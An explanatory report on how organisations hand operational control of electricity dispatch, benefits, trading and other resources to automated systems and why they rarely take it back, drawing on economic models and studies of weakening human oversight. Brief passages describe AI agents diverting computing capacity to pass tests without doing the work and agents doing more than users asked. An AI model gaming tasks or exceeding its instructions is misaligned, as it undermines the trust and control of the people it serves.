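# Why societies hand control of key resources to automated systems and do not take it back

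## What does it mean to hand over control of a resource, and to take it back?

Automated systems now make a large share of the routine decisions about money, electricity, transport, public benefits and, increasingly, armed force. Organisations and governments handed over these decisions over several decades, mostly one task at a time and mostly because the machine was faster or cheaper. Taking a task back has often proved slow or expensive, and in many cases nobody has tried. Some AI researchers fear that these handovers could add up to *gradual disempowerment*, a hypothesised process in which AI replaces people step by step until they no longer influence the economy, culture or the state. Any assessment of this hypothesis depends on what counts as having, losing and regaining control. An electricity control room shows all three on a small scale.

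### From deciding to approving to watching

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at every moment, so a person or a machine has to tell each plant how much to generate. For much of the twentieth century, a human dispatcher did this. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from a US energy laboratory, starts its timeline of control-room tools with the slide rule. Dispatchers used tools of that kind to work out which plant could supply the next megawatt most cheaply, then passed on the order.

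PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid across all or part of thirteen US states and Washington, DC, abandoned that arrangement long ago. Its software searches for the cheapest set of plant outputs that keeps the power lines within their limits. According to *Markets Gateway to Case Approval Timing for ESR Dispatch* (Benner, 2018), the software offered the dispatcher three plans every three minutes. The plans were for ten minutes ahead and assumed low, expected or high consumption. The dispatcher reviewed them "for reasonableness" and chose one. PJM's slides on the procedure (PJM, 2020) showed the dispatcher approving a plan by pressing one of three buttons, marked plus, zero and minus. The chosen plan goes out to the plants in about ten seconds (PJM, 2024).

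Dispatchers still exercise some judgement when they press that button. They use their experience to check whether the outputs make sense, according to PJM (2019), and they can refuse a plan that looks wrong. The check takes time, which PJM accepted in order to avoid approving an unreliable plan. Over the year to August 2018, 4.8% of approvals took longer than ten minutes, and Benner, an engineer at PJM, called the delay a "human performance variable". Benner attributed the long delays to software upgrades and market failovers, so slow dispatchers were not the only cause.

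In July 2020 PJM told its federal regulator that one of its principles for future changes was to "automate dispatch decisions and minimize the need for operator discretion", while keeping enough discretion for reliability (PJM 2020). Under its long-term proposal, a plan would take effect automatically if no dispatcher approved it within five minutes. PJM wanted more analysis before adopting this, and its slides from January 2024 still show an approval step. In New York, the grid operator's tariff already provides that a program "will make binding" decisions on which units run (NYISO, *Real-Time Markets and Schedules*, 2025). A plant therefore starts without anyone having to approve it, though the control room may still be able to override the program.

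Engineers in other fields grade automation the same way. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), software at level 2 forecasts risks and suggests remedies, but people initiate every action. At level 3, it drafts plans for a whole mission and submits them for approval, though it already handles faults on its own. At level 4, it carries out its own plans and reports afterwards, and people check on it on a regular schedule.

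*Operational control* means making the moment-to-moment decisions about how a resource is used. *Formal authority* is the legal right to overrule, change or remove whoever or whatever has operational control. A *key resource* is something many other activities depend on, such as money, energy, transport, public benefits or armed force. A *handover* is the transfer of operational control from people to an automated system. A handover can be partial. At PJM, the software draws up the plans and a person picks one, so the two share operational control.

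People can keep their formal authority over a resource after handing control of it to software. Under marked-up tariff text from PJM (2022), the operator "shall approve" a plan for each five-minute period. If PJM adopted automatic approval, the dispatcher would keep the same right to reject a plan and could keep the same three buttons, but a new plan would take effect unless the dispatcher rejected it, instead of waiting for approval. The software would then be running the grid alone whenever the dispatcher was busy or trusted the screen.

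People can also have the authority to override an automated system but no working way to do it. PJM's filing cites a 2016 event at another US grid organisation, whose operators could not manually override their dispatch software's instructions. Generation fell about 3,227 megawatts short of what the area needed, and the system's frequency dropped to 59.83 hertz, against a standard of 60. PJM does not suggest that the operators lacked the right to intervene.

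### Grades of taking control back

Definitions of control over AI mostly concern what the system will do or want. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects dozens of them, and one is closer to the control-room problem because it refers to the human ability to "retain or regain control of a situation". But regaining control can mean very different things, and it helps to distinguish three of them.

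A *supplier switch* replaces one automated system with another. A *manual fallback* is people's ability to run the resource for a limited time when the system fails or someone switches it off. A *full return* means that people resume operational control permanently.

| | Staff | Skill | Equipment | Data | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier switch | A project team; the daily staff barely change | Specifying, buying and testing software | A new system, usually running beside the old one for a while | Records that the new system can read | A contract that permits exit, sometimes a regulator's consent |
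| Manual fallback | Enough trained people on shift or on call | Recent practice at doing the task by hand, often at lower volume | An override that works, and displays and communications that survive the failure | A current picture of the resource from outside the failed system | Emergency rules that allow slower or cruder service |
| Full return | A permanent workforce and a budget for it | The whole craft, and people able to teach it | Workplaces and tools designed for human speed | Case histories with reasons, beyond the machine's outputs | Rules that no longer presuppose the machine |

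Even switching suppliers can take years. In slides from 2018, Benner expected PJM's new market software in 2019 or later. PJM received the first instalment of the new real-time engine in November 2024, according to *Next Generation Energy Markets Update* (Fernandez, 2025). A later edition of the same update reported that a second had arrived by September 2025 and a third was due that December (Fernandez, 2025). PJM's dispatchers gain no operational control from the switch, since it replaces one program with another and they still choose among computed plans.

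Manual fallback is the grade that safety engineers usually have in mind. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) allows full AI control of some functions, provided that after a fault the operators can drop to lower levels of automation and intervene in fine detail. This is hard to achieve because the people who step in need to know what the system was doing. CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, warned in 2024 that reducing human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. Some arrangements that look like a fallback put nobody in charge. When PJM's dispatch program fails, one option in the 2022 tariff text is to keep the last approved plan in force, so the grid runs for a while on the program's earlier output.

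Hiring dispatchers would be the easy part of a full return to human dispatch. PJM's tariff requires PJM's own software to calculate prices every five minutes for every node in its network model, which no team of people could do. Returning to human dispatch would mean rewriting the market's rules to work with fewer and less precise prices, and persuading every company that trades on the current prices to accept the change.

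Success at one grade is weak evidence that the next is achievable. A ministry that has changed software vendors twice has not shown that it could manage without one, and an airport that can handle landings manually for an afternoon may be unable to staff that for a year.

### Why control stays where it is

When an organisation leaves a machine in charge, the simplest explanation is that the machine is still better at the job. Another is that it is no longer better, but changing would not be worth the expense and effort. A third is that changing would be worthwhile, but nobody is able or entitled to decide on it. In all three cases, an outside observer sees only that the system keeps running.

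Let A be the yearly value of the work under the automated system, and H its yearly value with people in control. Let s be the one-off cost of changing from one way of working to another (the switching cost), spread over the years in which the change would pay off.

- If H is no greater than A, the system is still better, and keeping it is ordinary efficiency.
- If H is greater than A but by less than s, people would do the work better and the change would still lose money.
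- If H exceeds A by more than s, a return would pay. If it still does not happen, the obstacle lies in who can decide.

Suppose a benefits agency would gain 2 million a year by replacing its software with human caseworkers, but rebuilding the offices and training the staff would cost 30 million, or 3 million a year over ten years, ignoring interest. The agency sensibly keeps the software, even though it would choose the caseworkers if both options were ready at the same price. This report calls that inertia, and economists call it lock-in. The term inertia applies here only when a system stays in place because switching costs too much or because no one is able or entitled to decide. A system that survives because it works better is not a case of inertia, even if people are uneasy about it.

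Who may decide matters more than it first appears. PJM could not change on its own which five-minute interval its prices applied to. A committee took the matter up in June 2019, PJM's members voted in July 2020, and PJM then asked the federal regulator to let the change take effect that October, sixteen months after the committee began, even though this was a technical correction that almost nobody opposed. By contrast, in June 2020 PJM alone altered a software setting to change how often the dispatch program ran, and it considered its own manuals the right place to record the change. An operator can therefore hand over control by changing settings, but once the law mentions the software, taking control back requires a legal process.

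The handover itself changes H, because H depends on how many people still know the work and on whether the surrounding institution still has room for them. This worry is much older than AI. A machine may be "still better" than today's staff only because nobody has trained new people for twenty years. Whether to call that efficiency or inertia depends on whether we compare the machine with the people available now or with those who would have been available without the handover.

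### Butler, Wiener and Weizenbaum

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article he published under the name Cellarius in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. In the novel, the Erewhonians have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, after a professor argued that machines were evolving faster than people and would become their masters. He worried more about dependence than revolt, arguing that people serve machines because they can no longer live without them. The Erewhonians take back full control through a civil war. The story is not evidence, but it sets out the choice clearly. The Erewhonians act early because they expect to be unable to later.

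The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took Butler's prediction seriously. Wiener (1960) complained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people dismissed it because they assumed they could always interfere with a machine made by man. He replied that a machine may be subject to human criticism in theory, but the criticism may come too late to matter, just as a driver with working brakes can still hit a wall by reacting too slowly.

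Wiener also pointed out that someone with a working off switch can lack the information needed to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, yet the patient cannot stand because the patient does not sense the body's position. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Nothing in that factory is fast by human standards, and the owner has the authority and the means to stop it, but learns too late that there is a reason to. PJM's dispatchers are better placed because they have plans they can inspect and minutes in which to do it. But Benner found that approvals came fastest during the morning and evening ramps, when consumption changes quickest, which leaves dispatchers the least time for a second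 look.

Wiener did not discuss the institution around the machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, did so in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage quoted at length in Carr's *Eliza's World* (2008), he argued that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". Weizenbaum admitted that this was virtually a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into some human activities may be an irreversible commitment. He also made a bolder historical claim, that post-war society had not needed the computer to survive. Government and business adopted it without much criticism and rebuilt themselves around it, and then needed it to survive in their new form.

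Weizenbaum had direct experience of one such institution, having worked on the first computer system for deposit accounts at the Bank of America, as *Computers and People* (1976) noted when it reprinted part of the book. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview for MIT's student newspaper, he calls the computer "a fundamentally conservative force" that saved institutions such as banks, which might otherwise have had to change (quoted from the copy posted by the blogger orsenthil, 2003). Institutions were probably both preserved, as he says in the interview, and rebuilt, as he says in the book. A bank that can no longer process its paper by hand has to shrink, reorganise or automate. If it automates, it keeps its outward form but gives up the other ways it might have coped, which it would need for a full return.

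Kevin Kelly of *Wired* answered Carr by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout the quoted passage, which reads just as well that way. Printing also became indispensable and irreversible, and Kelly thinks we are better off for it. He is right that irreversible dependence is not harmful in itself. But people still decide what gets printed, while a society that cannot give up its dispatch or benefits software depends on that software to make decisions.

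## Why does each step towards automation look worth taking?

A society comes to depend on dispatch or benefits software through many separate decisions, most of which look sensible to the people making them. For example, managers at a public agency that decides benefit claims and has no rivals might consider letting software handle the routine claims.

Managers can easily put a figure on most of the gains from automating claims and include it in a budget request. Once the software is running, each extra claim costs almost nothing to decide, and claimants get an answer in seconds. The agency can handle a sudden rise in claims without hiring anyone. Two people in the same circumstances also get the same answer, which a large group of caseworkers cannot guarantee.

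The costs are harder to budget for. Suppose the software has a 2% chance each year of failing badly enough to stop payments for a month. The agency then has an 82% chance of going ten years without such a failure, and during those years its accounts will show only savings. Consistency also makes some failures worse, because an error in how the software applies a rule affects every claim the rule covers, not just the claims one caseworker handles.

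Other costs fall on people outside the organisation. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task their owners never wanted, such as passing a test without doing the work. The owner keeps formal authority but cannot reverse an allocation that the agent has already carried out. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that hits every firm becomes. Each firm treats that risk as fixed because its own share is too small to matter, so its calculation can be correct for itself and still leave out the harm to others. Firms can therefore collectively invest too much in AI, and under Pinter's conditions a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. However, Pinter also constructs a two-sector case where firms invest too little in one sector,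 because expanding it would raise prices in the other and draw the agents there back to useful work.

### What it is worth to be able to go back

An organisation that automates may also lose the ability to reverse the decision. Economists worked out how to value that ability in a debate about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that somebody wants to develop. The development would be permanent, but people who preserve the land this year can still develop it next year. If they will know more by then about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has extra value today because they can act on what they learn.

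*Option value* is the value of being able to change a decision after learning more. Arrow and Fisher called their version quasi-option value because economists already used "option value" for a concept that depends on risk aversion. Quasi-option value exists even without risk aversion, so a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes should still count it.

Dixit and Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that spends money it cannot recover also gives up the chance to wait for better information. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) counts this lost chance as a cost of investing. A project is therefore worth starting now only if it would earn enough to cover the value of that chance as well as the money spent.

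Suppose an organisation has automated a service and kept a reserve crew who could run it by hand. The crew costs 1 million for the year. There is a 10% chance that the organisation will have to abandon the system at the end of the year. Returning to manual work would then cost 10 million with the crew and 60 million without it.

| Cost in millions | Keep the crew | Dismiss the crew |
|---|---|---|
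| Crew's cost for the year | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of returning to manual work, if necessary | 10 | 60 |
| Expected cost of returning (10% chance) | 1 | 6 |
| Total expected cost | 2 | 6 |

If there is a 10% chance that the new system has to be abandoned, and abandoning it would cost 50 million more without the crew, then dismissing the crew adds 5 million in expected costs. It saves only 1 million, so the organisation loses 4 million on average. Keeping the crew is worthwhile if the chance of abandonment is above 2%, because 2% of 50 million is 1 million. A manager who believes the chance is 1% would be right, given that belief, to dismiss the crew. The decision depends on whether the chance is 1% or 10%, and there is little data on how often new systems have to be abandoned.

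If the manager's superiors judge the decision before the year ends, dismissing the crew looks right whatever the true risk was, because the accounts already include the saving but not the 60 million. At the end of the year, nine out of ten managers who dismissed their crews will still look right. If the risk stays at 10% a year, a manager who moves on five years after the dismissal has a 59% chance of leaving before anyone needs the crew.

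The cost of dismissing the manual crew may never appear as a bill. Suppose the automated system merely disappoints, and keeping it would waste 30 million. An organisation with a crew would pay 10 million to return to manual work. Without a crew, returning would cost 60 million, so the organisation would keep the system and lose the 30 million. Dismissing the crew has then cost it 20 million, but no accountant will trace that loss to the dismissal.

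### Managers who answer for this quarter

Many finance executives say they would make this kind of choice. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives and received answers from 401 firms. They asked what executives would do if their company was about to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Only 8% would alter accounting assumptions.

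Another question asked the executives about a project that would return 16% when the company's capital cost 12%. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company could still meet analysts' earnings forecast, but at 59% if the same project would make it miss the forecast by ten cents a share. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) argued that companies chasing earnings targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds had.

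This can happen even when investors see through it, as in a model the economist Jeremy Stein published in 1989. Investors in the model use current earnings to judge a company's prospects, and managers can raise current earnings by giving up larger earnings later. Because investors expect managers to do this, they mark down every company's reported earnings. A manager who doesn't do it reports lower earnings, and investors mark those down too. The executives whom Graham and colleagues interviewed described something similar. They believed that the market expects any healthy firm to "find the money" to hit its target, so even a small miss looks like a sign of hidden trouble.

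The survey has weaknesses as evidence. Nine in ten of the executives approached did not answer, and those who did were predicting their own behaviour. On average, they were more likely than not to take the project even when it put the forecast at risk. If investors react to a miss as severely as the executives believe, avoiding one may be their best choice.

It is also unclear whether the stock market is to blame. The sample included 46 private companies, which have no share price, and their executives' average chance of taking the project still fell from 79% to 63%. The group is small and had to imagine an analysts' forecast, but their answers hint that having a target to hit matters more than having shareholders, and public agencies have targets too. The survey did not ask about automation, but a reserve crew is like maintenance in that the spending shows up now and the benefit comes later,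 if at all.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

A firm considering AI while the technology improves quickly can deploy it now, run a pilot, or wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by the investor Tewari (2026), compares these three choices.

In each of the model's two periods, the firm's earnings from AI equal its own know-how multiplied by the frontier, which measures how good and cheap the AI on the market is. In Tewari's illustrative figures, the frontier is 1 today, the firm's know-how is 0.8, and full deployment costs 2, which the firm cannot recover.

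A firm that deploys in the first period pays the cost of 2, starts earning, and learns from deployment, which raises its know-how to 1. But it has built its operations around today's AI, so it captures only part of any later improvement, a share Tewari calls modularity. A firm that waits spends nothing, sees how far the frontier has moved, and deploys in the second period only if that would be profitable. A firm that runs a pilot spends 0.12, earns nothing from the pilot itself, and raises its know-how to 1.2 before making the same later decision. For the firm that ran a pilot, deployment becomes profitable once the frontier reaches about 1.67, compared with 2.5 for the firm that only waited.

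| Expected frontier | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | **0.054** | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | **0.117** | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | **0.358** | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | **0.726** | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | **0.947** | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Deployment is the best choice when the firm can upgrade easily. When it cannot, a pilot is best if the firm expects a lot of progress, and waiting is best if it expects little. For example, deployment and the pilot would both lose money at an expected frontier of 1.4 with only 20% captured.

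Faster progress can make deploying now less attractive. By Tewari's formula, a firm that expects a frontier of 1.8 should deploy if it can capture at least about 48% of the improvement. If it expects 2.4, it needs to capture about 73%, because the higher frontier raises the value of a pilot more than the value of deployment.

Uncertainty makes a pilot more attractive because the firm can decline to deploy if the frontier turns out to be low. If the frontier is certain to be 1.8, a firm that has run a pilot would earn 1.2 times 1.8, less the deployment cost of 2, which leaves 0.16. If the frontier is equally likely to be 1.2 or 2.4, the average is still 1.8, but the firm would deploy only at 2.4, earning 0.88, and would get nothing at 1.2. Its expected gain is therefore 0.44, nearly three times as much (ignoring the pilot's cost and the discount for delay). A firm that had already deployed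 would gain nothing from the wider spread because it would have to take the bad outcome as well as the good one. Uncertainty often makes waiting more attractive too, but not in this example, because without the pilot's know-how even a frontier of 2.4 would be too low to justify deployment.

The model is useful mainly for its logic. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and chose the numbers to illustrate the three outcomes. The model assumes that modularity costs nothing, and includes rivals only in a short extension, as a cost of delay. It also doesn't allow a return to manual work, so it values only the option to adopt later. A pilot would also preserve the option to return, but only if existing staff kept doing the job during the pilot.

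So it is important that the firm can stop the pilot. Tewari recommends deciding beforehand which results would lead the firm to deploy the system and which would lead it to abandon it, and warns that without such a rule a pilot can become a permanent expense. Pilots in real organisations, unlike Tewari's, also tend to do some useful work, and managers who have come to rely on that work may find it awkward to end the pilot.

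### Why checking weakens as systems improve

Many organisations try to keep a handover safe by having a person check the machine's output. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which it costs more to get somebody to check an AI properly as the AI becomes more reliable.

In a simple example, an AI drafts items and a worker receives a bonus for each correct one. Checking a draft catches every error but takes effort that the worker values at $1. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus from 90% to 100%, so the bonus has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. That minimum rises to $100 at an error rate of 1% and to $1,000 at 0.1%. The employer pays the bonus on every correct item, including those the AI would have got right anyway.

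Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme that rewards only accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds even if the employer uses random spot checks or compares workers with one another. The proof assumes that the employer cannot fine workers. An employer who could charge a worker 1,000 dollars for a missed error would not need to pay such large bonuses, but might have trouble hiring.

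Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. If the employer slips a known mistake into 5% of the items and pays 20 dollars for each one caught, checking is worth an average of a dollar per item to the worker, however good the AI becomes. The payments cost the employer about the same. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or workers will learn to spot them and skip the rest.

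Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists other rational responses. A company might delay the better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert, or stop checking and accept an occasional failure. The summary also recommends AI with predictable weak spots, so that people know where to look. Dropping the checks will probably appeal most to a manager who sees the checker's salary in the accounts every month and a failure only once in many years.

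Workers can have good reason to skip checks even without a badly designed bonus. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) looks at someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out alone. It shows that accepting is rational whenever the person's advantage in accuracy is smaller than the burden of the effort divided by the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 10, a wrong one loses 10 and the effort of thinking is as bad as losing 1, a person should accept the AI's answer even when it is up to five percentage points less likely to be right than their own.

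People can pay less attention when a machine helps them and still resist its advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

### What people do with AI agents

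Programmers were among the first to use AI agents heavily, and their work leaves detailed records. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

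Approval may have risen because the AI's code got better. Yu and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, since they had no direct measure of the code's quality and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025. They do show that approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. They read the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The study shows that people checked less but does not establish whether that was a mistake.

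The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar permission prompts, and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Several also said that agents did more than they had asked for while staying within their permissions, so even a careful approval did not determine what the agent would do.

Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, are more favourable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving every step and instead watch the work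 and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would be a sensible use of attention. Interruptions may also have increased partly because an agent that needs no approvals gets further before anyone has a reason to stop it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with the agent. Partway through, the company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them more careless than they would be at work, but users outside the experiment also approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they are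 more demanding when the question seems worth their time.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making that check the default for individual and team subscribers, in place of approval by the user. Anthropic has an interest in agents that run longer without interruption, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is strong evidence for the change. Once people have stopped checking carefully, automating the checks looks like an improvement, and measured by the share of dangerous commands blocked, it is. If the automated check blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The experiment did not test how well people judge an approval prompt after hours without having to judge any.

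## Does competition force the handover on those who would rather wait?

A manager who doubts a new system can keep a reserve crew, run a pilot or wait, as long as the organisation can afford it. Competition may take that choice away. If a rival's software does the same work for a third of the cost, the rival can cut its prices, and the cautious firm loses customers until it automates or closes. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper on the debate over AI and jobs, the more alarmed side thinks competition from "AI-first businesses" could speed up layoffs. A similar fear in military affairs is that a country whose officers approve every shot will lose to one whose weapons fire on their own.

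The argument holds only if the automated rival has a real advantage, after counting the cost of its failures, and can use it to take customers or territory from those who hold back. There must also be no rule that makes everyone wait, because waiting costs a firm much less if its rivals have to wait too. How badly a holdout loses matters too. A firm that earns slightly less than its rivals can carry on for decades. Strictly speaking, competition forces it to automate only if it can no longer cover its costs without doing so.

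The argument from competition applies to some parts of the state better than others. A benefits agency has no rival that could take its claimants. Armies do have rivals, and no higher government can impose a rule on them all, but they fight so rarely that generals mostly have to guess whether automation gives them a real advantage.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Falk and Tsoukalas made the competitive argument precise in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026). Their model concerns lost consumer demand, not lost control, but part of its logic applies to both.

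In the model, identical firms sell to the same customers, who include the firms' own workers. Each firm chooses the share of its tasks, α, to give to AI. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- s is the saving per task, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- ℓ is the demand lost per task, meaning the spending in this sector that disappears when AI replaces a worker.
- N is the number of firms.
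- k is the integration friction. Fitting AI into the firm costs kα²/2 per task, so each further step of automation is harder than the last.

Suppose the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.3, so s is 0.7. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income elsewhere and spend half of any income in this sector. Each automated task therefore lowers workers' income by 0.7 and the sector's sales by half of that, so ℓ is 0.35.

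A firm that automates one more task saves s and pays kα in extra friction. The sector loses ℓ in sales, but all the firms share those sales equally, so this firm's own revenue falls by only ℓ/N. It keeps automating until the saving no longer covers the friction and its own small part of the lost sales:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss:

α = (s − ℓ)/k

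With five firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 0.7 − 0.07 = 63% of its tasks. If the firms decided jointly, each would automate 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%. The table shows one firm's change in profit per task compared with a sector where no firm automates.

| | Four rivals automate 35% | Four rivals automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| The firm automates 63% | 0.100 | 0.022 |

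The firm earns 0.039 more by automating 63%, whatever its rivals do. All five firms therefore do so, and each earns 0.022, when it would have earned 0.061 if all had held back. Workers are worse off too. If integration is cheaper and the saving is smaller, automation can even reduce the firms' profits. For example, if the AI costs 0.8 and there is no friction, each automated task saves 0.2 but reduces the sector's sales by 0.35. Every firm still automates everything, because its share of the lost sales is only 0.07.

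In the basic model, competition doesn't force a firm to automate, because its best choice is the same whether its rivals automate everything or nothing. It automates because it keeps the saving while most of the loss falls on others. A firm that holds back doesn't lose customers, since the model divides sales equally. Falk and Tsoukalas get closer to the usual idea of a race in an extension where AI also produces more per task than a person does. A firm that automates further than its rivals then takes sales from them. All the firms try this, their gains cancel out, and they end up further above the cooperative rate than in the basic model.

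A monopolist would automate 35% of tasks, two firms 52.5% each, and a very large number of firms close to 70%. The number of firms matters less than one might expect, because the first competitor accounts for half of the increase over the monopolist's level.

### A tax on automation

Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the harm that automating it does to the firm's rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 0.28 in the example. A firm facing that tax automates 35% of its tasks (0.7 − 0.28 − 0.07). If the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, their profits rise to the cooperative level.

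Other policies do less in the model. A tax on profits shrinks the gains and losses from automating in the same proportion, so firms make the same choice as before. A basic income adds the same amount to sales however much a firm automates. A voluntary agreement helps in proportion to its membership. If three of the five firms acted together, they would automate 49% of tasks while the other two stayed at 63%. Retraining can work because it reduces ℓ. If displaced workers recovered all their income, firms would automate the right amount without a tax. If those workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

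Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only the tax closes the gap, but in their model a law limiting each firm to automating 35% of its work would do just as well, because the firms are identical. The tax has an advantage where firms differ, because those with the most to gain can still automate the most. But a tax office would have to find out how much of its work each firm had automated, and a country that taxed automation alone might drive the work abroad.

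The reasoning applies to control when firms share the harm. Suppose all the firms in a sector rely on the same pool of trained people when their systems fail, and each firm that automates stops training people. The pool shrinks for every firm, and the firm that caused the loss bears only about 1/N of it. Pinter's model of AI agents that divert computing capacity has the same structure. The reasoning does not apply to a reserve crew that only one firm would use, because that firm bears the whole loss from dismissing it. There is no estimate of ℓ for lost skills, so the formula cannot show whether firms automate slightly too much or far too much.

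### Owners who spend, and rivals who meet again

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. When Falk and Tsoukalas instead assume that owners spend half, each firm's rate falls from 63% to 58%, while the cooperative rate stays at 35%. The remaining gap comes entirely from integration costs, which the model treats as money that nobody in the sector receives. Without those costs, the problem disappears once owners spend a share ℓ/s of their profits in the sector, which is also half with these numbers. In practice, somebody earns the money that firms spend on integration and may spend some of it in the sector. The 58% rate therefore overstates how robust the trap is, at least where AI saves much more than it removes in demand.

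Governments can also restore demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, start from the same problem, that each firm ignores how its automation reduces everyone else's sales. If policy does not react, the result can be a slump, though they do not predict one. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom. This may be hard, because automation pushes up inflation at first, and later the interest rate needed for full employment may fall below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest adding employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes. But firms in their model always automate as much as the technology allows, so good policy removes the loss of demand without slowing the handover.

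Falk and Tsoukalas also let firms choose only once, whereas real rivals compete year after year. The five firms could agree to stop at 35% and threaten to go to 63% if anyone broke the agreement. A firm that broke it would gain 0.039 in the first year and lose 0.039 every year after. The agreement is therefore worth keeping for any firm that gives next year's profit at least half the weight of this year's, which is not a demanding condition.

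Falk and Tsoukalas reply that firms cannot see how far their rivals have automated, that cheating is harder to detect when there are many firms, and that automation is hard to reverse. The first two points are strong. The third is weaker, because the threatened punishment is to automate, and firms can do that even if they cannot undo it later. Five large firms might sustain an agreement to hold back, if competition law let them make it, but thousands of call centres could not.

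### A race measured in millionths of a second

Researchers have directly measured a race in financial markets. As recently as the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades, but almost all trading is now electronic. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that this change made trading clearly cheaper, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. So the machines had a real advantage over people, and the race that followed was between machines.

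Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at 100.00. The price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, and each share is now worth 100.05. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while its rivals send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so a rival whose order arrives before the cancellation can buy the shares for 0.05 less than they are worth. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

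Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the speed race on the design of the market. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment, one firm's message still arrives first and earns a profit. Firms therefore keep spending on microwave links and on space next to the exchange's computers to get faster. They estimated that arbitrage between the futures and the fund alone was worth about 75 million dollars a year.

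To measure sniping as a whole, Aquilina and colleagues needed data on failed attempts to buy or cancel. Ordinary market data leave these out, but the London Stock Exchange records them. The researchers obtained all the messages for the 350 largest UK companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, about 2.2 billion according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

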